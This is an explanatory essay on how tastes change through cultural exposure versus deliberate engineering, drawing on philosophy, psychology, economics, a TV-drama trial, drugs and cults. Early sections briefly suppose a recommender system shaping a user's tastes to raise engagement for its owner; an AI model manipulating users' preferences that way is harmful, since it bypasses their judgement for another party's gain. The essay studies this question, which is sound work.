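# Whether people endorse changes of taste that come from cultural exposure, and how engineered preference change compares

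## What it means to change a taste and to endorse the change

Preference change is a shift in what a person wants or likes. For example, a child who hates olives may grow up to enjoy them, and someone who moves to another country may, after a few years, come to want its food, its music, and perhaps its way of spending a Sunday. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out that for most of the history of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, theorists assumed that preferences stay fixed. If preferences can change, the cause of the change matters. People are rarely troubled by a taste someone acquired by living abroad, but the same taste looks suspect if a cult or a drug produced it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have begun to ask how to judge a taste that a machine produced.

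Nora Ammann, who writes on philosophy and AI, illustrates the difference with three invented people who don't love jazz at first but come to love it.

Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who loves jazz, and is so bored that he secretly sleeps through parts of it. Still, he has an inkling that he is missing something in the music. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, but gradually the music begins to sound different to him, and he comes to love it as much as his friend does.

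Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz. The cult wants every member to love jazz, so it uses coercive persuasion, with elaborate psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs. Elsa comes to love jazz.

Finley has no opinion of jazz. A recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows next, serves Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

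Jazz is a good example because hardly anyone thinks it wrong to love it. Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, so if Elsa's story is disturbing, the reason must be how she came to love it. Ammann expects most readers to find Daniel's change largely unproblematic and Elsa's largely objectionable. She places Finley's in between, because Finley was passive and the platform was pursuing its owner's commercial interests, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. She acknowledges that this is an appeal to intuition. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues more broadly that human values can change and that some changes are legitimate while others are not, so AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For example, a recommender that detected Daniel asleep at the concert and never showed him jazz again would leave his tastes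 as they were, but might still do him a disservice.

### Preferences, tastes and genuine change

A preference is a ranking of one option above another that guides choice. After his weeks of listening, Daniel ranks an evening at a jazz club above an evening of television, and when he has to pick, he goes to the club. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as an evaluation that belongs to somebody and compares at least two things. Because a preference belongs to somebody, Daniel could have granted, even while bored, that jazz is great music in some impersonal sense without preferring to hear any. Because it compares things, a preference also differs from a desire, which has a single object. At the concert, Daniel may well have had some desire to hear the music and some desire to sleep, and his preference was how he ranked the two.

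A taste is a preference based on what a person enjoys or appreciates, and many preferences are not tastes. In her first month Elsa might prefer attending the cult's listening sessions to missing them because she is afraid, and later she might prefer attending because she loves the music. She makes the same choice in both cases, at least while the cult is watching. This is a problem for the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have mostly not gone that far. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, and anyone who wants to know whether the cult changed Elsa's taste or only her attendance needs something like their view.

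A genuine preference change is a change in what a person wants for its own sake, not in what they know about how to get it. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the contrast with someone choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns that one of them has won, and then she strongly prefers it, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. In Ammann's story, Finley comes to want the music. If Finley had started going to jazz clubs because a video mentioned free drinks, Finley would only have learned where to get drinks.

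One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking for reasons. Daniel prefers this club to that one because the band is better, and he wants the better band because he wants to hear jazz played well, and at some point he has nothing left to offer except that he likes it. A preference which rests on no further preference is what Strohmaier and Messerli call fundamental, and a change at that level is a genuine change. (Some economists argue that changes at that level never happen, and that only people's information and circumstances vary.)

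Information can cause a genuine change of taste. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses his appetite for company after a letter tells him that someone he loved has died. The news changed him, but it did not give him a reason, in light of his other wants, to like parties less. Similarly, Finley's videos were presumably full of facts about jazz, but that does not show that Finley merely became better informed.

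The cases also differ in that Daniel reversed a ranking he already had, while Finley acquired one for the first time. Strohmaier and Messerli count both as preference change, which seems right. But Finley had no earlier opinion for the videos to override, and so had less to complain of in that respect than someone who already firmly hated jazz.

### Exposure and engineering

Cultural exposure is contact with a culture's products, people and practices, where no one arranged the contact in order to change the person's preferences. The concert Daniel slept through is an example, provided his friend wanted company and was not trying to change his taste. Engineered preference change is a change in preferences that a person or an optimising system brings about because of the effect the change will have. Elsa's is a clear example, because the cult wanted members who love jazz and chose its methods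 because they would make people love it.

Finley is harder to place. The company presumably has no interest in jazz. If the system showed jazz videos only because Finley kept clicking on them, the new taste was a by-product. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls this an externality of changing behaviour. If the system had detected that people who become jazz obsessives watch more videos, and selected for that, it engineered the taste in the full sense. Finley would not be able to tell which had happened.

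Daniel's case is also difficult, because he went to all those later concerts to change what he liked. Taken literally, the definition makes him the engineer of his own taste, so "engineered" cannot simply mean "bad". A drinker who asks her doctor for a drug that dulls the wish for alcohol is also having her preferences engineered, at her own request. Franklin and colleagues discuss an account on which manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while processes people start in themselves, such as learning, are fine. People worry about Elsa because somebody else designed the change in her, for the designer's purposes and by means that bypassed her judgement.

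### Wanting to want

The usual vocabulary for approving or disapproving of one's own desires comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or go to a concert. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but has no desire to take the drug. More often, people want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He then compares two addicts in the same physical condition, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan cleverly how to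 get the drug but never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. For Frankfurt, second-order volitions are essential to being a person, and a creature could reason very well without having them.

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Daniel had one before he liked jazz, because he wanted to be someone who loved it. Finley, as far as the story goes, had none, and may have drifted into the obsession without asking whether it was welcome, much as Frankfurt's wanton lives with his craving. Some people defend a feed by pointing out that its users don't complain. That is weak evidence that users endorse their tastes, because they may never have considered the question.

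Endorsement on reflection is approval of a preference, or of how it arose, after informed and unhurried thought. Suppose Elsa leaves the cult, learns exactly what its leaders did to her, and thinks it over for a year. She might keep the records and condemn the cult, which would be consistent because she is judging two things, the taste and its history. Franklin and colleagues call the second sort of judgement a "preference-change preference", meaning a preference about how one's preferences get formed. Her enthusiasm while still inside, drugged and surrounded by believers, would not have been endorsement on reflection. Franklin and colleagues also caution that calm and full information are themselves standards that people may or may not accept, and that some people feel their true wants show up in emotional moments.

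A more serious weakness of approval as a test is that it can be installed along with the taste. A competent cult would install both a love of jazz and pride in loving it, and Elsa's desires would then line up as neatly as Daniel's. Course notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College raise a version of this problem for students, which is whether it matters how a person's two levels of desire came to agree if something outside her control, such as her upbringing, caused the agreement. They also raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second level, since one can always ask whether Elsa wants to have the pride. Frankfurt was not trying to settle Elsa's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describe his view as an account of free will that later writers absorbed into the debate on autonomy, or self-government. *Disputing Autonomy*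 (2008) distinguishes structural theories in that debate, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, such as those of Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. Roughly, structural theories concern how a person's desires fit together, and procedural ones put more weight on how she came to have them or how she could examine them.

Nobody's tastes are wholly their own work, so it would be a mistake to demand that they be. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that culture and society influence everyone deeply, so autonomy should not require being the ultimate source of one's desires, only being able to assess them critically. Daniel, for example, got his curiosity from a friend and is no worse off for it.

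### Three questions

A preference is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever its content. Ammann takes the word from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. For example, an election can be fair even if it installs a dreadful government. She judges the legitimacy of a preference change by how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and Finley's change seems legitimate in some respects but not in others.

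Any new taste raises three separate questions: whether the taste is good, whether the person approves of it, and whether she acquired it in an acceptable way.

Elsa's case shows that a good taste can have an unacceptable history. Ammann gives a more extreme example, a button that would magically turn everyone against war. Although the result might be excellent, she thinks pressing the button would be illegitimate unless it worked through some sophisticated process that secured legitimacy for everyone involved. She accepts that this standard means giving up some good changes.

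A person can also approve of a taste that is bad for him. Frankfurt describes an addict who fights his craving, another who never thinks about it, and a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. The willing addict's delight does not make the addiction good for him, and we can't tell from it whether he first took the drug out of curiosity or because somebody slipped it into his food.

A person may not endorse a change of taste even if it came about in an acceptable way. Daniel could come to love jazz exactly as before, but find that it has displaced the choir he used to sing in. He misses the choir, no longer enjoys it, and wishes he had left jazz alone, even though the taste is harmless and nobody wronged him.

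People often confuse these questions, and it helps to separate them by holding the process fixed and varying the taste. Suppose Daniel had felt that he was missing something about roulette, and had spent several weeks in casinos until he loved it. Many people who were happy with his learning to love jazz would be uneasy about this, and much of their unease would be about roulette. Some of it would be about the process, which is not quite the same because casinos are designed to keep people playing. Ammann has a further reason for leaving the goodness of the taste out of her account. When people's values change, the standards they use to judge the change also change, and it is unclear whose standards should decide.

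### Between the concert and the cult

Cultural exposure and engineering are the two ends of a range, and much of what shapes taste lies between them. An advertiser intends to make people want something, but addresses a crowd, and people can usually recognise an advertisement. A teacher who plays Duke Ellington to a class of twelve-year-olds also intends to change what they like. She does it openly and for their benefit, but they are not free to leave. A recommendation feed adapts to each person, perhaps without anyone at the company intending to change that person's taste in jazz. These influences differ in who intends the effect, how closely they fit the individual, and how easily that individual can notice them and walk away, so their order along the range depends on which difference one cares about most. Schooling may be the hardest case. Ammann still wants to test her account against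 parenting and education, and a child, unlike Daniel, has few settled preferences from which to object.

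## How exposure to a culture changes tastes

Daniel listened to jazz for several weeks before he loved it, and several processes could explain the change. He may have grown used to the sound, or learned to notice things in the music that he had missed at the first concert. Going to the club may have become a habit, or he may have come to share his friend's enthusiasm. Someone who moves to another country goes through all of this at once, for years, with food and manners as well as music, which makes each process's contribution hard to measure. Psychologists have studied repetition in the laboratory, and economists have used shopping records to study habit.

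### Liking that grows with repetition

The mere exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more simply because repeated contact has made them familiar. The psychologist Robert Zajonc coined the term in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence about how often words occur and how favourably people rate them, about contact and attraction between people, and about familiar music. Such evidence doesn't show whether exposure leads to liking or the reverse, since people may well play a song often because they like it. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how often each thing appears. Zajonc showed people unfamiliar words and characters up to 25 times, and the more often they had seen one, the more favourably they tended to judge it.

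Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why people come to like things they encounter repeatedly. One is that a thing becomes easier to take in each time, and people experience that ease as liking. The other is that people are wary of anything new, and the wariness fades if nothing bad happens. On either explanation, the person doesn't have to notice anything good about the thing. A newcomer to a city might come to like the sound of its trams without ever thinking about it.

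Liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures and then levels off. Simply Psychology cites a 2017 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which covered 268 curves of liking against exposure and found that liking eventually falls for things people see but not for things they hear. However, at least one experiment with music did find a fall among people who were listening closely, as Daniel was, so he might still come to like jazz less if he hears too much of it.

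The effect also fails to appear in some settings where one would expect it. Chow and co-authors (2022) wondered whether repeatedly seeing pictures of the staff and of each other could help older people settle into care homes. But they found no mere exposure effect for faces, the British Psychological Society reported. They suggested that people may hesitate to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone, in which case the effect might still exist outside the laboratory.

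If mere exposure explained every change of taste, a migrant would come to like whatever her new country had most of, whether or not it was any good. Her liking something would then be no evidence of its quality. She would have no particular reason to trust the tastes she grew up with either, since exposure would have produced those too.

### Good and bad paintings

In a 2003 study, the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed psychology undergraduates a set of Impressionist paintings, some famous and some little known, and showed the little-known ones four times as often. These students later preferred the little-known works more often than students who had not seen the paintings. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a great deal about which works enter the artistic canon.

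All of Cutting's paintings were good, however, so his result does not show that people would come to like bad ones. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment with paintings by John Everett Millais, a leading English painter of the nineteenth century, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics have described as kitsch. They chose little-known Millais paintings that roughly matched Kinkade's in subject and colour.

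Midway through ordinary university classes, students in the experiment saw images of some paintings once and others four or five times over the course. According to a press release, *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings over seven weeks and then rated how much they liked each of the 60 images on a ten-point scale. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* gives the total as over 100 students, including a control group who saw the images only at the end.

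The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. According to the Leeds release, students liked Millais's paintings more after exposure, but according to the Tennessee release, their ratings of his work did not change significantly. In their own summary in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) claim only that students' liking for Millais did not decline the way their liking for Kinkade did.

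Meskin's explanation is that people need time to see what is wrong with a bad painting. He compares it to a badly made beer, which may seem all right at the first sip but undrinkable after a few glasses. If he is right, exposure both makes a painting familiar and gives people more chances to find out what it is like. Both effects might make people like a good painting more, but seeing the flaws in a bad one could lower their liking by more than familiarity raises it.

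The evidence for this is limited to one good painter, one bad one, and students at one university, who may have picked up the idea that people like them don't hang Kinkade's paintings. Repetition may also simply strengthen whatever reaction people start with. Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), in *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, reported a decline in liking for negative images that had nothing to do with artistic merit. Meskin and colleagues reply that Kinkade's paintings are not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean, which seems fair, since they are sentimental landscapes rather than pictures of, say, wounds.

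The researchers also propose exposure as a rough test of quality: with exposure, people will come to like bad works less and good works more. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because on the Tennessee account people did not come to like the good paintings more. When looking for more bad art for follow-up experiments, the researchers considered the painter Armen Eloyan, but dropped him because they were coming to like his pictures, which should not happen with bad art. This risks circularity, because researchers who exclude every bad painting that people come to like are certain to find that people don't come to like bad paintings.

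Still, the Kinkade result counts against the view that exposure can make people like anything. Daniel's weeks of listening could have made jazz seem even duller to him, and he was free to give up. Because the process could have gone the other way, his coming to love jazz is some evidence that jazz has something to offer him. Elsa's love of jazz is much weaker evidence of that, because the cult meant to keep working on her until she loved it.

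### Learning to notice more, and to notice less

In Ammann's story, jazz starts to sound different to Daniel before he comes to love it, because he is learning to hear what it offers. He might notice that the saxophonist is varying the opening tune, which would give him something to follow during the long solo that once sent him to sleep. Repeated listening helps, but attention probably matters too.

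One experiment tested whether how people listen to music affects their liking for it, separately from how much they hear. Researchers asked 325 people to rank four styles of music, then played them a song from the style they had ranked third. They told some listeners to imagine the song as background music in a film about their own life and gave the others no special instructions. Everyone then heard a second song in the same style. Those who had imagined the film rated it 4.48 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 4.09. Both groups had heard the same amount of music, so the difference came from how they listened. The difference was small and followed only a couple of minutes of music, and it doesn't show that anyone acquired a lasting taste.

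Enjoying some activities takes skill as well as attention. *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) gives the example of downhill skiing, which frightens and frustrates most beginners and becomes thrilling only once they can do it. Many activities in a culture are like this. For example, a foreigner will not enjoy puns in the local language until she knows it well enough to understand them.

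Chapman and Gneezy describe two other ways exposure can change tastes, habituation and conditioning. In habituation, a response weakens after frequent exposure, so the bitterness of coffee eventually stops putting people off. In conditioning, people learn to associate a taste with its effects. Coffee tastes unpleasant at first, but because it reliably comes with caffeine, the taste itself can become pleasant after enough cups. Conditioning can also create dislikes, and a single bout of nausea can put someone off a food for years.

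How well a person can explain a new taste depends on which of these processes produced it. Daniel can explain what he hears in a solo, and a friend who doubts him can listen for it. A coffee drinker whose liking comes from habituation and caffeine can point to much less in the flavour. That doesn't make her liking suspect, since hardly anyone demands reasons for liking coffee. But to decide whether to endorse the taste, she would have to think about how coffee affects her life.

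### Habit, and the shopping of people who move

Much of the best evidence about people who change their surroundings concerns groceries. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) matched the purchases of about 38,000 American households, across 238 kinds of product such as canned soup and cough drops, with a survey of where the shoppers had lived. For each kind, they took the two best-selling brands and calculated the leader's share of purchases of the two. This share varies a good deal from state to state, so they could use people who had moved between states to separate the effect of where a shopper lives now from the effect of where she used to live.

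On average, movers close about 60 percent of the gap between the two states as soon as they arrive. Half of the remaining gap takes about 25 years to close, and even after 50 years movers still differed detectably from lifelong residents.

Suppose that the leading brand of cola has 70 percent of purchases in the state a woman leaves and 40 percent in the state she moves to. On arrival, 60 percent of the 30-point gap closes, so the brand's share of her own purchases falls to about 52 percent. After 25 years, half of the remaining 12 points have gone, and her share is 46 percent. If the gap kept halving at that rate, her share would be 43 percent after 50 years. A woman who moved at 30 would then be 80, and her share would still be 3 points above her new state's.

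Bronnenberg and colleagues account for this with a model of habit. The probability that a shopper picks the leading brand is

y = αμ + (1 − α)k

Here μ is the probability that someone with no experience of either brand would pick the leader, given the local prices, shelves and advertising. k is the leader's average share of the shopper's own past purchases, with recent years counting for more. α is the weight on present conditions, which the researchers estimate at about 0.62, and the remaining weight goes to past experience. With α rounded to 0.6, the result for the woman in the example is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 percent.

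After that, only k has to change, and it changes slowly because each new year of purchases is added to all the earlier ones. The influence of each year's purchases fades by only about 2.6 percent a year. Older movers adapt more slowly than younger ones because they have more past purchases. But the preferences of people who moved after the age of 25 also converge toward those of their new neighbours, so childhood does not fix these preferences permanently.

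The model also implies that short interruptions have almost no lasting effect. If a brand with half the market cuts its price enough to raise its share to about 56 percent, then restores the price after a year, its share falls to 50.1 percent. By the same arithmetic, a year abroad should barely change what someone buys after she comes home.

The first 18 points are not evidence of a change of taste, because on the day the woman unpacks she has the same past as the week before and presumably the same likings. But she now shops in a different place, where the locally popular brand may be cheaper or have more shelf space, and her old brand may be hard to find. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the jump to such conditions, though they could measure only some of them. In their more careful estimate, prices explained about 20 percent of the variation between markets, and adding two kinds of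 promotion raised this to only 21 percent. They had no data on shelf space, which may explain a good part of the rest.

The slow part is better evidence that the shopper changed. The small number of households that moved during the study had bought much the same brands before moving as other people in their home state. This suggests that movers were not unusual to begin with, for example by already having tastes between those of the two states. For brands introduced after a person moved, the state she came from made no detectable difference, as one would expect if experience with a brand was what mattered.

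But exposure can change what a shopper buys without changing her taste. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" to mean willingness to pay, whatever the reason for it, and say their data can't fully distinguish habit from learning. The woman might keep buying her old cola because she enjoys it more, because she believes it is better made, or because she picks it up without thinking. Chapman and Gneezy give the example of a student who cycles home after class every day, and who sets off for home out of habit even on an evening when he has a dinner elsewhere that he would rather attend.

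Habits are easier to tell from tastes when they are expensive to follow. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite the economist David Atkin's finding that migrants within India will pay higher prices for the foods common in their home state. In *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (2016), Atkin found that these migrants get fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours, even in households close to malnutrition. Such households have a strong reason to think about what they buy, so absent-minded habit is an unlikely explanation. Some migrants might not know how to cook the local staples, but it seems likely that many simply want the food they grew up with.

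### Copying other people

People also take up tastes from those around them, and the shopping data offer some indirect evidence of this. Bronnenberg and colleagues sorted their products by whether people consume them in company with the brand name showing. They classed beer, crisps and cigarettes as visible, but not toothpaste or frozen pasta. Past experience counted for more in the visible categories, although movers would be expected to switch faster there if they quickly copied their new neighbours. Copying may matter but build up over decades, so that a man who has watched his father and his friends drink one brand of beer is slow to leave it. Or new neighbours may not have much influence on what people buy. The researchers decided for themselves which products were visible, and they don't claim that visibility causes the difference.

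Copying often starts with behaviour. Chapman and Gneezy describe someone who dislikes coffee but starts drinking it to fit in with friends. He acts as if he likes it, perhaps hoping that he eventually will. He may succeed, or he may only convince himself that he likes it. A migrant who orders the local speciality at every office lunch could be in the same position, and her colleagues could not tell. She could learn something about her own tastes by noticing what she eats when she is alone.

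This kind of change can look less respectable than Daniel's, because the wish to belong has nothing to do with the coffee. Cults also use that wish. But the coffee drinker's friends are not trying to change him and would probably not mind if he ordered tea, whereas Elsa had good reason to think the cult would mind a great deal.

### Whether anything has really changed

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker denied that such cases involve a change of taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same across people. Someone who listens to a lot of music builds up a skill that lets her get more out of each further hour of listening. She wanted musical enjoyment all along and has become better at producing it for herself. On this account, Daniel never changed what he wanted for its own sake. Chapman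 and Gneezy similarly think that skiing lessons let people discover a preference they already had.

Preference discovery is the idea that people have fixed tastes but must learn from experience what they are. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) gives the example of a co-author who had always assumed she would dislike celeriac, but liked it when she finally tried it. In the paper's model, a shopper called Alice starts out not knowing how much she will enjoy each good. Trying something new means giving up something she already knows she likes, so she does it only if the possible benefit over the rest of her life is large enough, and she never tries some goods. Her remaining mistakes tend to be underestimates, because she tries the foods she overrates and learns better, but may never try the ones she underrates. Eventually she stops trying new things and her choices settle,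 so an observer might wrongly conclude that she knows what she likes.

On this view, exposure to another culture is valuable because it makes goods easier to try. Alice is less likely to find out how much she likes goods that are expensive or rare, and moving abroad can make rare goods common. Delaney and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment, and people did leave some goods untried and undervalue them. But the goods were fictitious, and the experimenters had fixed in advance how much each good was worth to each participant. The experiment therefore shows how people search when their tastes are fixed, but it can't show that their tastes for real food or music are fixed.

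An experiment in China fits the discovery account, though it fits others too. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the encouragement ended. Perhaps, like Alice, the students had underestimated something they would have valued all along. Perhaps they already wanted accurate news and learned that foreign news was more reliable than they had thought. Or perhaps reading it gave them a new interest. Because the encouragement was deliberate, the experiment is a less pure case of cultural exposure than moving house, and is closer to programmes designed to change people's norms.

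Acquired tastes are harder for the discovery account to explain. In the model, Alice learns exactly how much she likes a good the first time she has a meaningful amount of it. This fits the experience of people who love sushi at the first bite. But many people dislike their first several cups of coffee and later enjoy the taste, while Alice would have no reason to try a second cup if she disliked the first. Months of drinking coffee could either uncover a liking that was there from the start or create a new one, so a defender of the discovery account would need further evidence that the liking was already there.

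Stigler and Becker can explain coffee more easily, because they can say that the drinker has learned how to enjoy it. But they can say this about almost any change of taste. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a man who loved parties loses his taste for company after a death, and one could say that he has lost some of his skill at enjoying company. "Skill" then means little more than whatever makes the difference between liking and not liking. Economists may have good reason to describe tastes as fixed, since it stops them from explaining every puzzling purchase with an invented change of taste, but this isn't evidence that tastes are fixed.

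A reader of Ammann's essays made a related objection in an online comment. The reader argued that people have some ultimate values they would not want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values, which are means to the ultimate ones. For example, Daniel might always have valued beauty and learned that jazz is a way to get it. This explains some cases. But if "ultimate" just means whatever a person would not want to change, then any change they welcome is instrumental by definition, and Daniel's story could never count against the view. The reader also conceded that real people are too confused and inconsistent to have values that never change.

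Chapman and Gneezy suggest testing whether someone's taste for an activity has changed by imagining a magic button that delivers the activity's outcome without the activity. If she would press it, she was only after the outcome, and her taste has not changed. A coffee drinker who wants caffeine or her friends' approval would press the button, but one who has come to love the taste would not, and would presumably be happy with a good decaffeinated cup on her own. By this test, some acquired tastes are genuine changes, because a person who would not have drunk coffee for its own sake at the start now would.

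The test is less clear for Daniel. If the outcome is an evening with his friend, he would reject the button because he wants the music too. If the outcome is musical enjoyment, it is hard to say what the button would deliver, since what he enjoys is listening to jazz. Stigler and Becker could always describe the outcome as musical enjoyment and so say that nothing basic had changed.

But if they are right, Elsa's basic wants did not change either. She always wanted whatever she now gets from jazz, and the cult used drugs and coercion to make her better at getting it. That description makes what the cult did no more acceptable, and Daniel still has no complaint against his friend.

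## How preferences are changed on purpose, by people and by machines

Daniel's friend took him to one concert and did nothing more, whereas the cult that recruited Elsa wanted a particular result and kept working on her until it got it. Anyone who sets out to change what another person wants needs control over something that affects that person, such as the advertisements they see or the company they keep. It also helps to know whether the attempt is working. An advertiser may learn only that sales in a region rose by 2 percent, while a cult leader who has breakfast with Elsa can see her roll her eyes and respond that same morning.

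How much Elsa can notice also matters, because she can't resist an influence she doesn't know about. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong partly because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand.

An attempt to change someone can succeed by changing their beliefs, their behaviour or their tastes, and any of these can change without the others. Suppose a government campaigns to get people to eat lentils. A man may come to believe that lentils are good for his heart, buy more of them, or start to enjoy them. He might buy them because they are cheap and still dislike them, or believe the campaign's claims and buy no more lentils than before.

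Opinions about policy are harder to classify. Someone who starts to support a sugar tax may have learned something about diabetes, or may have come to care more about other people's health. If a researcher asks him to rate the tax from 0 to 100, his rating won't show which of these happened.

### Conditioning and advertising

Advertisers use the same kind of conditioning that makes coffee taste good to people who drink it for the caffeine. They may show a car on an empty coast road with a good song playing, hoping that some of the pleasure of the road and the song attaches to the car. Repeating the advertisement also makes the car familiar, and familiarity alone can make people like it more. Advertisements that only give a price may change what people buy without changing what they want.

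An advertiser controls the message and can pay to show it more often. Traditional feedback is slow and measures groups rather than individuals. For example, a company can run a campaign in one city but not in a similar one, then compare sales. It may learn that the campaign worked without learning whom it influenced. Viewers can usually recognise an advertisement, but they can't easily tell how much of their liking for a car came from the song in its advertisement.

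Higher sales are weak evidence of a new taste. Bronnenberg and colleagues fitted a model of grocery habits in which nearly all the sales gained from a temporary price cut disappear when the old price returns. A seller can also keep customers who don't like the product. Franklin and colleagues discuss "sludge", tactics that steer people in the seller's interest against their own, often by making something slow or needlessly complicated. Someone who tries for forty minutes to cancel a subscription and fails is still a subscriber, but probably likes the service less than before.

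### A television drama with a purpose

Some institutions openly try to change preferences. In a review of how preferences form, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the examples of moral education, which aims to develop values such as fairness and tolerance, and public health programmes that try to change people's wish to smoke. Television producers can pursue similar aims through stories.

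*MTV Shuga* is a drama series that the MTV Staying Alive Foundation created to promote safer sex among young Africans. Its third season, filmed in Nigeria, had eight 22-minute episodes, with plots about HIV testing and stigma. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested this season in a randomised trial. According to *MTV Shuga*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, they recruited 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 in seven towns and chose 80 screening sites, such as schools and community centres. At 54 sites, picked at random, people watched the whole season in two sittings a week apart. At the other 26, they watched *Gidi Up*, a drama about similar characters with no educational content.

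Eight months later, people who had seen *Shuga* knew more about HIV (by 0.13 standard deviations), and their attitudes to people with HIV had improved (by 0.10). Both effects are small compared with the usual differences between individuals. The effects on behaviour were clearer. The researchers gave everyone a voucher for a free HIV test, and about 6.4 percent of *Shuga* viewers used it, compared with 3.3 percent of the others. Among women who came to the researchers' health camps, about 1.4 percent of *Shuga* viewers tested positive for chlamydia, compared with 3.1 percent of the comparison group.

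However, viewers did not report using condoms more often than the comparison group did. *Shuga* also made no difference to their choices in a game that offered either packs of condoms or a sum of money. At half of the *Shuga* sites, the researchers added clips about what other young people in the area believed, to see whether viewers would follow their peers, but the clips had no further effect on attitudes towards HIV.

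These results don't show that anyone acquired a new taste. Most viewers presumably wanted to be healthy before the screenings, and some learned when and why to get a test. The condom game came closer to measuring a preference, because players had to give up money, and it showed no change.

The results on domestic violence, the theme of a subplot, are harder to explain by viewers learning new facts. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco (2019), in *Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence*, found that men who had seen the series were 21 percent less likely to justify violence eight months later than men who had not. They may have come to care more about the victims, or they may have learned which answer respectable people give. They seem unlikely to have simply copied people they saw as like themselves, because attitudes improved among viewers who remembered the subplot's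 characters but not among those who identified with them.

The producers controlled the script, which was the same for every viewer, and they got feedback slowly. They held focus groups with young people around Lagos while writing, according to J-PAL's *Improving youth sexual health through educational entertainment*, and later used the trial's results to adjust the messages in five further seasons. Viewers could easily tell that the drama favoured HIV testing, but they may have been less aware that the subplot was changing how they thought about a neighbour's marriage.

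### Drugs

A drug can change what someone wants without any message. Doctors prescribe naltrexone for alcohol dependence because it blocks brain receptors that help make drinking pleasurable, and in some people this weakens the desire for alcohol. Disulfiram, an older treatment, can also keep people from drinking, but it does so by making them ill if they drink. Someone taking it may want alcohol as much as ever and abstain to avoid the illness.

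The doctor controls the substance and the dose, and asks the patient how things are going. The doctor can therefore adjust the treatment somewhat to the individual, but has little choice over which preference changes, since no pill gives people a taste for jazz in particular. Elsa's cult would have had to pair its drugs with the music so that she came to associate the two, or use the drugs to weaken her resistance to its other methods.

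Drugs can also change what people want unintentionally. Some people who take certain medicines for Parkinson's disease develop strong urges to gamble, which often fade when the doctor lowers the dose. An urge caused by a drug can feel much like any other, so a patient may mistake it for an ordinary new interest unless she has read the leaflet and knows to ask whether the tablets caused it.

### Closed groups

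A closed group such as Elsa's cult can control most of a person's surroundings. Recruits typically get a warm welcome and learn only later what the group expects of them. The group fills their time and discourages them from seeing old friends, until nearly everyone they talk to is a member. Members show approval when a recruit says the right things and withdraw it when she doesn't. Some groups also press people to confess their doubts, which shows the leaders where to apply more pressure.

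The demands usually start small. Elsa might agree to attend a listening session, then to praise a record in front of the others, and finally to give up her flat and move in. Each step can change how she sees the next one. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often value an option more after they have chosen it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to persist with a failing course of action if they have already invested a lot in it. Once Elsa has given up her flat, she would find it painful to decide that jazz was not worth it.

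Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers of preference, from short-term wants to abstract values, with practical goals and a person's sense of identity in between. Naltrexone acts on a short-term want. A cult also works on identity, because someone who sees herself as a member has a reason to want what members want, and to feel ashamed when she doesn't.

The cult's feedback is immediate and personal, but it takes a lot of labor because somebody has to sit with Elsa and watch her. She can notice much of what is happening, including that she has moved in and no longer sees her sister. But she may experience each step as her own decision, and the people most likely to point out the pattern are the ones she has stopped seeing.

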